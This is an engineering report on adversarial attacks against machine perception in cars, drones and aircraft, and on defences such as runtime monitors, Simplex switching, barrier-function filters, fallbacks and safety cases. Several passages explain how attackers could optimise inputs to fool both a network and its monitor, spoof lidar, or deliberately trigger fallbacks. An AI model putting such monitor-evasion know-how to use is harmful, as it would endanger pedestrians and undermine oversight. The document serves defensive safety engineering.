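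choose d in D to maximise L(f(x + d), y) − λ·M(x + d),

and raises λ until the result no longer triggers an alarm. The monitor makes the search harder, because fewer changes now fool the network and keep M low at once. But most learned monitors are themselves neural networks, or use a network's features, so the attacker can compute gradients for them too. The attacks with which Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors were of this general kind.

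Florian Tramèr proved in 2022 that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. Suppose a classifier with a detector raises no alarm on a clean image x, and for every image within ε of x it either gives the right label or raises an alarm. A defender can then classify an attacked image within ε/2 of x by searching all the images within ε/2 of the attacked one for any that raises no alarm, and returning the classifier's label for that image. The search always succeeds because x is one such image. Any image it finds is within ε of x and raises no alarm, so its label is right.

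A detector that works up to ε therefore yields a classifier that is robust up to ε/2. The search would take far too long to run in practice, so the proof does not rule out useful detectors, but it does give a reason to doubt strong claims. For example, a detector that stopped nearly every attack of 8/255 per pixel on ImageNet would imply a classifier that withstands nearly every attack of 4/255, where the best hardened model in the earlier comparison reaches 62.1%.

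None of the driving, drone and aircraft tests above included an attacker who targeted the monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a change designed to fool both the detector and DINO could evade their monitor. Sahu and colleagues assume that the attacker is unaware of AD², and argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background noise would disturb. This is plausible for the blur and the interference, but less convincing for the ghost objects, because that attack already consists of calculated pixel changes and the attacker could include AD² in the calculation. An attacker designing a printed patch could do the same.

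An attacker may also want to set off the alarm. The runway monitor rejected 99.8% of slightly noisy images, so anyone who could add a little noise to the camera signal could shut down the function without fooling the network. A monitor made more sensitive to hidden attacks is easier to trigger this way, and the harm from a triggered alarm depends on how the machine responds.

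## What should the machine do when it doubts its perception?

When a machine cannot continue its task, it should reach a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. A car might stop at the roadside, and a drone might land. Reaching that state takes time and usually some working perception, so the response has to begin early and should not depend entirely on the sensor in doubt.

### The Simplex architecture

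In runtime assurance, a simple trusted controller can overrule or replace a complex untrusted one. The best-known version is Simplex, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. An advanced controller, which may contain neural networks, normally runs the machine. A baseline controller does little more than keep the machine safe, and a decision module switches between them. Engineers verify the baseline controller and the decision module, and do not have to repeat that work when the advanced controller changes.

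Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains why the aviation industry wants run-time assurance. Certification of aircraft software calls for tracing the software's behaviour back to written requirements, and nobody can do this for a trained network. The network may therefore behave unexpectedly, and the surrounding architecture has to keep that behaviour from affecting safety.

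The switch has to happen while recovery is still possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that have not yet broken a rule from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. In the braking example, if the switch happens when the car is 15 m from the pedestrian at 50 km/h, the car will hit the pedestrian at about 32 km/h even with a perfect baseline controller. The decision module has to switch before the distance falls to 20.7 m.

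The US Air Force has used runtime assurance in F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in the role of the advanced controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path and takes over shortly before it would be too late to pull up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings and radio calls from his instructor had no effect, and the system then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The system compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map, so it does not have to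 recognise the ground in an image, but a car cannot avoid pedestrians this way because no stored map shows where they are.

### Backup plans checked in flight

Building a baseline controller that is provably safe can be as hard as the original problem. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for one by checking each backup plan during operation. The advanced controller proposes one command, and the baseline controller adds further commands meant to bring the machine to safety. The decision module simulates the whole sequence and accepts it only if the machine stays safe throughout and indefinitely afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the machine follows the last sequence that passed.

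The machine always has a safe plan, because it starts with one and replaces it only with another safe plan. This guarantee holds whatever the two controllers output, provided the simulation is accurate.

The team tested the idea on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. They used the ACAS Xu networks, which were designed for two aircraft, as the baseline controller. With three aircraft and no decision module, two came within 175 feet of each other, less than the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. With the decision module set to keep aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. In a test with 15 aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet. The decision module also interfered less than the networks alone. Four aircraft that had swerved to stay 5,342 feet apart under the networks alone flew nearly direct paths with the module and passed 1,600 feet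 apart.

Each of these aircraft had exact data on the others' positions. The simulation also ran only 55 times faster than real time for a single aircraft. One processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could predict only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions, so a real system would need faster code or several processors. In a separate test with seven ground robots, the decision module allowed for bounded errors in position and speed and still finished its calculation in 1.5 milliseconds.

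### A second opinion on obstacles

If a decision module relies on a fooled network to detect obstacles, nothing prompts it to switch to the backup controller. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives the trusted part of a car its own perception. Baidu's Apollo, the full driving software, drives the car, while a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with a lidar algorithm that involves no learning. The algorithm distinguishes obstacles from the road by the angle between neighbouring laser points. It cannot tell a pedestrian from a bin, but it doesn't need to, because the car only has to avoid both. If the safety layer finds an obstacle in the car's way that Apollo has missed, the car brakes.

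Because the algorithm is plain geometry, the team could calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm always to detect it at a given distance. Let D be the reliable detection distance less a safety margin, a the car's deceleration and L the longest delay. The car can always stop for a stationary obstacle if its speed is at most

v = √((a·L)² + 2a·D) − a·L.

For the back of a saloon car, the simulation's settings give a limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. This corresponds to a D of only about 21 m, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 m. The settings assume a 0.01-second delay. With the half-second delay and 7 m/s² deceleration of the braking example, the limit drops to just over 50 km/h.

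In 2,400 simulated runs, a car approached a stationary vehicle at different speeds and distances. In a third of the runs, the team deleted that vehicle from Apollo's output. The outcomes with this fault matched those of a car that braked from the start when the speed was below the speed limit, but there were more collisions above it. The team also ran the lidar algorithm on 16 recorded scenes from Waymo cars, where it detected 7,402 of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. They inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to obstacles that the algorithm had split in two, leaving no real misses. Someone outside the team should repeat that inspection because the result depends on it.

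Bansal and colleagues did not examine the causes of the missed detections, including attacks. Their safety layer should help when an attacker fools a camera or a neural network. It offers little protection when an attacker erases a pedestrian from the lidar data, because both layers are then missing the same points. An attacker could also make the safety layer stop the car by injecting a phantom wall.

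### Safety filters

Simplex replaces the advanced controller's command completely, which can be abrupt. A safety filter changes the command as little as it can. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive in every safe state. For a desired command w, the filter finds the command u that

minimises ‖u − w‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γ·h,

where γ is a positive constant. A function h for which such a command always exists is called a control barrier function. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h never drops below its starting value times e^(−γt), so a machine that starts safe stays safe.

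For the braking car, h is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance:

h = D − v·t − v²/(2a).

When the obstacle is stationary, D shrinks at the rate v, and the condition becomes a limit on the acceleration u:

u ≤ (γ·h − v) / (t + v/a).

Take γ = 1 per second and a speed of 50 km/h. The car may hold its speed until the obstacle is 34.6 m away. At 30 m it must slow by at least 1.9 m/s², and at 20.7 m, where h is zero, by 5.6 m/s². (The formula treats the half-second delay as spare distance and assumes that the brakes otherwise follow the command at once.)

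All of this depends on D. Suppose an attacker makes the obstacle appear 20 m farther away, as the striped-pattern attack did to a stereo camera. When the obstacle is really 20.7 m ahead, the filter receives 40.7 m and calculates a margin of 20 m where there is none. The formula would then allow the car to accelerate at 2.5 m/s². If the error persists and the planner drives as fast as the filter allows, the car hits the obstacle at about 42 km/h. The theorem remains true, but its guarantee assumes 20 m of road that the real car doesn't have.

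### What a sensing margin costs

*Measurement-robust* filters allow for sensing errors up to a known limit ε. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) adds a safety term proportional to ε to the condition on h. For the braking car, where only the distance is uncertain, this amounts to subtracting ε from the reported distance.

The team tested the robust filter on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, that drove at 1 m/s towards a line it must not cross. Its camera-based position could be wrong by up to 0.4 m. With an ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line, but the real Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, the Segway itself also stayed behind the line. A Segway is harder to stop than a car because it has to lean back before it can slow down. The filter therefore also computed, 250 times a second,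 whether a backup controller could still bring the Segway upright in time.

A larger ε makes the machine more cautious even when its sensors are accurate. With ε = 3 m, the car at 50 km/h starts slowing at 37.6 m instead of 34.6 m, which passengers would hardly notice. With ε = 20 m, enough to cover the stereo attack, it would brake at 5.9 m/s² as soon as it detected a pedestrian 40 m away, and stop 20 m short of them. It would do the same for every queue at a traffic light, and other drivers would fill the gap, so a margin that large would make the car nearly useless in town.

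Cosner and colleagues chose the 0.4 m bound by comparing the camera's estimates with measurements from a motion-capture system, so it describes ordinary errors. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) estimates a learned model's worst error from how densely the training data covers each situation. This makes the filter more conservative in unfamiliar situations, but an attacker can cause a large error in a familiar one.

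Other researchers want less caution. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) proposes a filter that applies the condition only when h falls below a chosen value and otherwise leaves the planner's command unchanged, which avoids needless braking far from obstacles. Under the stereo attack, however, a filter that activates at a margin of 15 m would still be inactive when the real margin reached zero.

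### Choosing a fallback

Simplex and safety filters determine when to intervene, but engineers must choose what the machine does next. Every option relies on something that may also have failed.

| Fallback | What it relies on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Detection at short range | The car keeps moving if perception has failed completely |
| Stop in lane | Brakes | Rear-end collision, blocked road |
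| Pull over | A clear view of the kerb, cyclists and parked cars | The car moves through space it may misjudge |
| Hand over to the driver | A car that stays safe until the driver is ready | A slow or confused response |
| Ask a remote assistant | A radio link and a free assistant | Delay, an outdated view |
| Land a drone | Height and a clear spot below | People, water or wires below |
| Circle in an aeroplane | Position and fuel | The problem is only postponed |

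Slowing down is often underrated. At 30 km/h the car in the braking example needs 9.1 m to stop instead of 20.7 m, so a detector that is reliable only at close range may suffice. Bagchi and colleagues call this kind of response "just good enough" recovery, in which the system keeps its safety-critical functions and gives up the rest.

Stopping in the lane needs the least perception, but the car behind also has to stop. Suppose it follows one second behind at 50 km/h and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car brakes at 7 m/s² and the second brakes equally hard after that delay, they collide at about 35 km/h. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the driver behind has room to stop, but the first car travels 32 m while braking. A pedestrian 21 m ahead justifies the risk of a rear-end collision, but a vague doubt about the camera does not, so using one emergency response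 for every alarm is a poor design.

Pulling over clears the road but relies most on perception when it is least reliable. The San Francisco robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian was pulling over at the time. Landing has the same weakness. If a drone uses a vision-language model to pick its landing site, a printed sign can lead it onto an unsafe roof, so the fallback should use a site chosen before take-off if one is within reach.

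### Handing over to a driver

In many automated cars, the last fallback is the driver. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing was urgent. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels between 26 and 357 m.

Drivers probably respond faster to an urgent warning, but someone who has grabbed the wheel may still not understand the traffic. The car in the braking example has 1.4 seconds to detect the pedestrian, less than the fastest driver needed. A handover can deal with roadworks ahead or a camera slowly icing over, but in a sudden failure the car must be able to reach a safe state by itself. The F-16 example is an extreme case of the same problem, because the pilot was supposed to be the backup but was unconscious.

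### Remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis have no driver to hand over to. Their operators employ remote assistants, who usually respond to a query from the car or suggest a path and leave the driving to the software. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of the robotaxi company Cruise, said that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time in complex city traffic.

If each car needs help 3% of the time, a fleet of 1,000 keeps 30 assistants busy on average. A company with 50 assistants should cope as long as the cars get into difficulty independently. But if one event makes 300 cars ask for help at once and each request takes a minute, the last car is stuck for six minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction.

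On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis stalled at junctions, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes asked an assistant to confirm, and the surge of requests caused a backlog. Asking for confirmation is sensible for one car at one broken light, but it became a hazard when many cars did so at once. No attacker was involved, though someone who can disable traffic signals could produce the same result on purpose.

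A network failure could be worse, since it cuts vehicles off from the assistants completely. Bagchi and colleagues point out that wireless links can be slow or unavailable, so each vehicle needs dependable perception of its own to fall back on.

Even a prompt answer can be out of date when it arrives. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in factories. In its example, a planner decides to restart a conveyor, but an operator pauses the line to clear a jam before the command arrives. The command is still well formed, but it could now injure the operator. Checking commands against a copy of the plant's state just before release always left a gap, and pauses made from a few to over 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted went unnoticed. Only a check inside the controller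 that owns the state closed this gap. These were prototype tests with software controllers, but the lesson also applies to cars. A remote assistant's permission to proceed should take effect only if the car's own collision check still passes at that moment.

### Provoking the fallback

An attacker who wants to stop a machine can exploit its fallback behaviour instead of attacking its model. In July 2023, activists from the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel protested against the expansion of robotaxi services by placing traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars. The cars stopped and did not move again until someone removed the cone. Unlike an attacker with a roadside laser, the activists needed no knowledge of the software, no precise timing and no equipment beyond the cone.

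Stopping was defensible because a car with an unknown object on its bonnet may have a blocked sensor or have hit something, and driving on could be dangerous. The harm comes from where the car stops, for how long, and how many others stop with it. One car stopped on a quiet street is a nuisance, but twenty stopped on the route to a hospital could delay an ambulance.

Designers can limit the damage partly by choosing when the system returns to normal operation. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *latched* systems, which stay with the backup controller until a release condition is met, from *unlatched* ones, which return control as soon as the state is safe again. An attacker who switches a phantom on and off could make an unlatched car brake repeatedly, while a half-second attack could stop a latched car until an assistant clears it. A reasonable compromise is to slow down at the first sign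 of trouble, brake hard only when an obstacle appears inside the stopping distance, and resume at low speed after several seconds of consistent readings from more than one sensor.

An attacker can still exploit this compromise, because any car that stops for real pedestrians will also stop for a convincing enough fake. Most of the remaining remedies lie outside the car, such as employing enough staff to clear stalled vehicles, giving police and firefighters a way to move them, and limiting how many cars one operator sends into the same few streets.

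## Do several layers of defence add up to a safe system?

A car can combine a hardened detector, a cross-check, a monitor and a fallback, so that one catches what another misses. Adding a layer usually lowers the risk, but by less than multiplying the layers' failure rates would suggest, because the layers often fail for the same reason and must all act within the same few seconds.

### One attack, four layers

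The car in the braking example detects a pedestrian at 40 m and needs 20.7 m to stop from 50 km/h, which leaves 1.4 seconds. Suppose an attacker has stuck a printed pattern on the pedestrian's rucksack, and the pattern hides people from the camera's detector. The times below are plausible assumptions for a camera that takes 20 images a second and a lidar that scans 10 times a second.

| Layer | Time | What it must deliver |
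|---|---|---|
| Hardened detector | 0.15 s (three images) | Three detections in a row, enough for the tracker to accept the pedestrian |
| Lidar cross-check | 0.3 s (three scans) | An obstacle and its distance, measured without the camera |
| Monitor | 0.5 s (ten images) | A warning that the camera is the sensor at fault |
| Fallback | 0.5 s delay, then 2 s of braking | A stop within 20.7 m |

If the hardened detector still finds the pedestrian in a fifth of the images, and detections are independent from one image to the next, it produces three in a row in only about 15% of approaches. In the rest, the lidar has to detect the pedestrian, and even then the monitor has to determine which of the two conflicting sensors is wrong. If the monitor raises no alarm, the planner must either rely on the camera or brake for an obstacle that only the lidar reports. Braking saves the pedestrian here,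 but a rule to brake whenever only the lidar reports an obstacle lets anyone with a lidar spoofer stop the car.

If each layer waits for the previous one, the first three take 0.95 seconds, which is fast enough on a dry road. On the wet road of the earlier example, the car has only 0.64 seconds, so it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h even though every layer after the detector has worked. If the layers run in parallel, the slowest takes 0.5 seconds, so the car stops in time on both roads.

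### Why failure rates do not multiply

Suppose two layers each fail once in 100 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the layer has to work. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together once in 10,000 demands. Now let a share β of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both. With a failure rate p for each layer,

P(both fail) = β·p + ((1 − β)·p)².

For p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about one failure in 925 demands. Adding a third layer with the same shared failures improves this only to one in 999. Keeping two layers but reducing the shared part from a tenth to a hundredth improves it to about one in 5,000. Engineers therefore gain more by removing a shared cause of failure than by adding another layer that has it.

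Layers can also fail together even when they share no parts. Suppose one demand in ten occurs in bad weather, when each layer fails 9.1% of the time, and each fails 0.1% of the time otherwise. Each layer's average failure rate is still 1%. But even if the two layers are independent within each kind of weather, they fail together about once in 1,200 demands, because both fail mostly in bad weather.

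Common sources of shared failure include:

- **The same sensor.** A detector and a safety layer that both read one lidar miss the same pedestrian if an attacker erases the points.
- **The same training data.** Two networks trained on the same images may both be poor at detecting wheelchair users, and an adversarial example made for one often fools the other.
- **The same supplier.** Two products may contain the same chip or software library. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds shared communication links, calibration and power.
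- **The same weather.** Heavy rain weakens the camera and the lidar, and it also lengthens the braking distance.

Rahul Bulusu's *SoK* on resilience can help find gaps between layers. It classifies a disturbance by its origin, by the part of the system where it appears, and by whether it corrupts values, timing or the match between a model and the machine. Each defence covers only some combinations of these. Bulusu also describes a sound that makes a drone's gyroscope resonate and report false rotation. The false reading passes through the estimator to the flight controller and makes the drone unstable, so several components that are working correctly can act on one bad measurement.

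### What an adaptive attacker looks for

The calculations above assume that demands arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses them. In the first example, one situation in 1,000 defeats both layers. An attacker who can find and reproduce such a situation will defeat them nearly every time. Safety against this attacker depends on whether any allowed change defeats all the layers at once, and on how hard that change is to find.

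Extra layers can still help, because an attacker must find a change to the input that gets past all of them, and sometimes none exists. But weak defences may constrain the attacker very little. In 2017 Warren He and colleagues tested three defences for image classifiers, each combining several components. An attacker who knew all the components defeated all three defences with small changes to the image.

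An attack can also produce an error that the next layer is designed to accept. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed camouflage pattern makes the position reported by a detector shift as the viewing angle changes. Because the shift is smooth, a check for sudden jumps would have little to detect, and later stages treat it as real movement. In one case the car braked unnecessarily. The paper concludes that sensor fusion, consistency checks and patch defences reduce this weakness but do not eliminate it. Its conclusion about fusion relies on earlier studies, and its own tests used public datasets and a limited set of models.

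### Switching the layers on and off

Few experiments test several defences together in a driving system. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compare their work with six earlier studies. Two of those studies included automatic emergency braking and one included a human driver, but none included both.

They tested OpenPilot, open-source software that steers a car and keeps its distance while a driver supervises. In a closed-loop simulator, the car approached slower traffic at 50 mph in six scenarios, from two starting distances, with ten runs of each. The team added errors directly to the network's output, using sizes measured in earlier studies, rather than printing patches. One attack made the car ahead appear 10 to 38 m farther away, another changed the steering curve by 3%, and a third did both.

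Without any defence, all the attacked runs ended in an accident. The team tested different combinations of three layers: a simulated driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds, a check that blocks extreme acceleration and braking commands, and emergency braking. In the distance attack, emergency braking prevented 19% of the accidents when it used the attacked distance measurement and all of them when it used an independent sensor. The brake and its rules were the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from sharing the false measurement. The 100% is a best case, because the team assumed that the independent sensor was faultless and that the attacker couldn't reach it.

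The results can also be used to test whether the layers prevent accidents independently of each other. If one layer prevents a fraction a of the accidents and another prevents a fraction b, two independent layers should together prevent a fraction 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The fourth column of the table applies this formula to the measured rates.

| Attack, and data used by the brake | Driver and command check | Emergency brake alone | Together, if independent | Together, measured |
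|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, attacked data | 45.0% | 19.2% | 55.5% | 50.8% |
| Steering, attacked data | 45.8% | 40.0% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| Steering, independent data | 45.8% | 40.8% | 67.9% | 53.3% |
| Both, attacked data | 38.3% | 25.8% | 54.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, independent data | 38.3% | 41.7% | 64.0% | 51.7% |

The combined layers fell short of the figure that assumes independence in every row. In the second row, the emergency brake added only 1.5 points to what the driver and the command check achieved without it.

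Layers can even interfere with each other. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, more than any combination of layers. Chen and colleagues blame the emergency brake, which has priority over the driver and does little about a car leaving its lane. Their figures only partly support this. Adding the command check lowered the rate to 38.3%, and adding the brake then raised it to about 50%. They did not test the driver and brake together without the check, so the cause remains unclear.

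These percentages are less precise than they look. Each comes from about 120 runs, but the runs repeat only 12 situations, so a fall of 31 points could mean that the outcome changed in just four situations. OpenPilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs with no attack, ten of them when the car ahead braked to a stop.

The protection also depended on the driver's reaction time and the road's grip. The driver prevented 77.5% of the steering accidents with a reaction time of 1 second, compared with 40% at 3.5 seconds. The driver, the check and the brake together prevented 47.3% of the steering accidents, but only 18.3% when the team reduced the road's grip by three quarters, as on ice.

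A learned recovery controller did worse than the simpler layers against the distance attack, even though it received undisturbed data. It prevented nearly all forward collisions, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 65.8% of the runs.

These experiments used an attack that was fixed in advance and did not adapt to the defences. Other teams have yet to connect the layers they study. Sahu and colleagues, for instance, tested an attack detector but left the switch to a backup controller for future work. Nobody appears to have published a test in which an attacker optimises against a hardened detector, a cross-check, a monitor and a fallback together on a moving vehicle. Kshirsagar, in *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*, likewise finds that researchers mostly study robustness, explainability and human factors separately and have no common benchmark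 that covers them together.

### Arguing from partial evidence

Engineers who cannot test every combination have to argue for safety from the evidence they have, and they set out this argument in a safety case so that others can challenge it. The safety case starts with a claim about what is safe, where, and against which threats. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence, such as a test result or a proof. Assumptions are statements the argument relies on without proof.

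Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, explain how to build the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. The method, developed at the University of York, has six stages:

1. Work out from the machine's hazards what the component has to do.
2. Turn this into measurable requirements for performance and robustness.
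3. Specify and collect the data, keeping separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Train the model and test it on the internal test data.
5. Verify the model independently of its developers, by testing or formal proof, on data that did not influence the training.
6. Install the model in the machine, test the result in realistic scenarios, and monitor the assumptions during operation.

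Each stage ends with a written argument based on a template. The method covers only the learned component and relies on the stated assumption that the safety requirements for the whole machine are correct. A separate argument has to support that assumption.

AMLAS lists adversarial behaviour as one source of erroneous inputs, which engineers should record at the deployment stage, but gives no method for testing against it. In one of its examples, a pedestrian detector has an accuracy of 80%, and the car makes up for errors in single images by taking the majority result over several. Using this approach unchanged against attacks would be unsafe, because a majority result does not help if a patch causes the same error in every image.

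The most complete public example is a pedestrian emergency brake called SMIRK. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its software, its data and all 34 items of documentation that AMLAS requires. The system runs only in a simulator, on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The network must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, and in 99% of five-image sequences it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

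Even this simple task took a long list of requirements and 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, and the case still leaves out deliberate attacks. The team gave security a low priority because the safety standard it followed excludes such attacks.

SMIRK also shows that a layer can reduce one hazard and increase another. Before the car brakes, the radar must report an object, the network must recognise a pedestrian, an anomaly detector must accept the image as familiar, and a set of rules must find the situation physically plausible. These checks prevent the car from braking for traffic cones. But if the last three each independently pass 95% of real pedestrians, the car brakes for only 86% of them. An attacker might be able to stop the car from braking without fooling the pedestrian detector, because an odd pattern on a coat could make the anomaly detector reject the image.

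### A safety case for the braking example

A safety case that includes attacks might start by claiming that, at up to 50 km/h on a dry road, the car stops before it hits a pedestrian in its lane, even if an attacker has placed printed patterns or specially made objects in the scene. The table outlines the support this claim would need.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's detector usually finds the pedestrian despite a printed pattern | Test-track approaches with patterns designed against this detector | Real attackers are no better than the testers |
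| The lidar check finds a pedestrian by 35 m if the camera does not | Test-track approaches in ordinary conditions | Nobody interferes with the lidar's signals |
| An unresolved disagreement makes the car brake before 20.7 m | Closed-loop tests with false data in one sensor | The software runs on time |
| The brakes deliver 7 m/s² within half a second | Brake tests | The road is dry and the tyres are sound |
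| **Weakest link:** no object defeats the camera and the lidar check together | Attacks designed against both at once | The testers have searched widely enough |

The first two claims protect the pedestrian only if the last one also holds, and testing the camera and the lidar separately cannot support it. The only evidence for it is a failed search, which is more convincing the more effort and skill went into it. Researchers have already designed objects that disturb camera, lidar and radar together, which is evidence against the claim. The car's developers could narrow the top claim to flat printed patterns, which hardly affect a lidar. The safety case would then be sound, and a regulator or an insurer could see which risk remains, but the pedestrian would be just as exposed to the other objects.

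AMLAS also requires monitoring of the assumptions during operation. The car can use a light sensor to detect that it has left the daylight conditions covered by its safety case, but no sensor can show that an attacker has found a weakness the testers missed.

### What miles driven can show

Developers often cite the distance their cars have driven as evidence of safety. A short calculation shows how much driving such a claim requires. According to RAND, a US research organisation, 32,719 people died on American roads in 2013, and Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. The death rate is therefore r = 1.09 per 100 million miles.

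If a car's true rate is r per mile and each mile is independent, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than r, the distance must be long enough that a car with that rate would complete it without a death at most 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes RAND's estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years, or 275 million miles, without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would pass the test only one time in 20. A major software update weakens the evidence because the miles were driven with the old version.

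Even a perfect record over this distance provides little information about attacks. Suppose one trip in a million is attacked and the average trip is 10 miles long. The 275 million miles then include about 27 attacked trips. If none of them ended in a death, the chance that such an attack kills someone could still be as high as 10%, at the same 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the kinds of attack that occurred, not to any that nobody has tried.

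Defenders of statistical evidence can fairly reply that a mileage record includes every failure that leads to harm, even shared failures that no engineer thought to list in a safety case. Gathering such a record also need not take decades. At RAND's rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation for injuries needs only about 3.9 million miles, although few injuries do not guarantee few deaths. After launch, 2,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day cover 275 million miles in two and a half years.

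Better statistics also help. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier estimates that it would take 5 to 30 billion miles to prove various degrees of improvement over human drivers. Those estimates used the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. With no crashes, for example, the usual Gaussian formula gives an uncertainty of zero. The paper proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes.

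The same reply applies to attacks. Passengers care about the total risk, which is the frequency of attacks multiplied by the chance that one causes harm, and mileage measures this product even when neither factor is known. If attackers rarely target cars, the record correctly shows a low risk. But the record covers only the period in which the cars drove, and a single published pattern that works on every car of one model could make attacks more common within days.

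Developers can use the same statistics on staged attacks, where they control how often attacks occur. If a car stops safely in all 300 independent approaches, each with an attack drawn from a stated set, developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate against that set is below 1%. These tests take days instead of years, so a team can repeat them for each software version and each newly published attack.

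## What do standards and laws require?

None of the road-vehicle rules in force described below requires every new car model to stay within a maximum failure rate under staged attacks. They require manufacturers to look for risks, reduce them and document the result, but do not specify how much robustness is enough. The table separates rules that apply in December 2026, rules that governments have agreed but not yet applied, and voluntary rules.

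| Rule | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle cybersecurity | In force, binding in countries that apply it |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Approval of driverless vehicles | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval of automated driving systems | Agreed, in force from late January 2027 unless enough countries object |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Automated driving systems, for a wider group of countries | Adopted in June 2026, binding only through national law |
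| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Authorisation of self-driving vehicles | Passed in 2024, full operation planned for late 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI | Passed in 2024, duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety of machines | Passed in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 |
| ISO, SAE and UL standards | Engineering methods | Voluntary |
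| US federal guidance on automated driving | Safe development and deployment | Voluntary, under revision |
| European aviation guidance on AI | Machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems | Not binding |

### A sticker on a stop sign

Six documents could apply if an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign, a car's network fails to recognise the sign, and the car drives into the junction.

| Document | What it covers | Does it cover the sticker? | Evidence required |
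|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | No, because the camera, computer and network all work as designed | Hazard analysis, safety requirements graded by risk, failure-rate targets for hardware |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise without a fault | Yes if it is graffiti, no if it is an attack | Tests of known scenarios and a search for unknown ones |
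| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity engineering | Yes, if the manufacturer includes sign recognition in its threat analysis | Threat analysis, risk ratings, tests of the chosen measures |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity, as a condition of approval | Arguably | Risk assessment, countermeasures, test results, an audited management system |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components in vehicles | It covers the network's weakness, but defence against attackers belongs mainly to ISO/SAE 21434 | Safety requirements for the component, evidence on data and testing, a written safety argument |
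| UL 4600 (2023 edition) | Safety cases for autonomous products | Yes, as a security threat that affects safety | A safety case, an independent assessment, measurements during operation |

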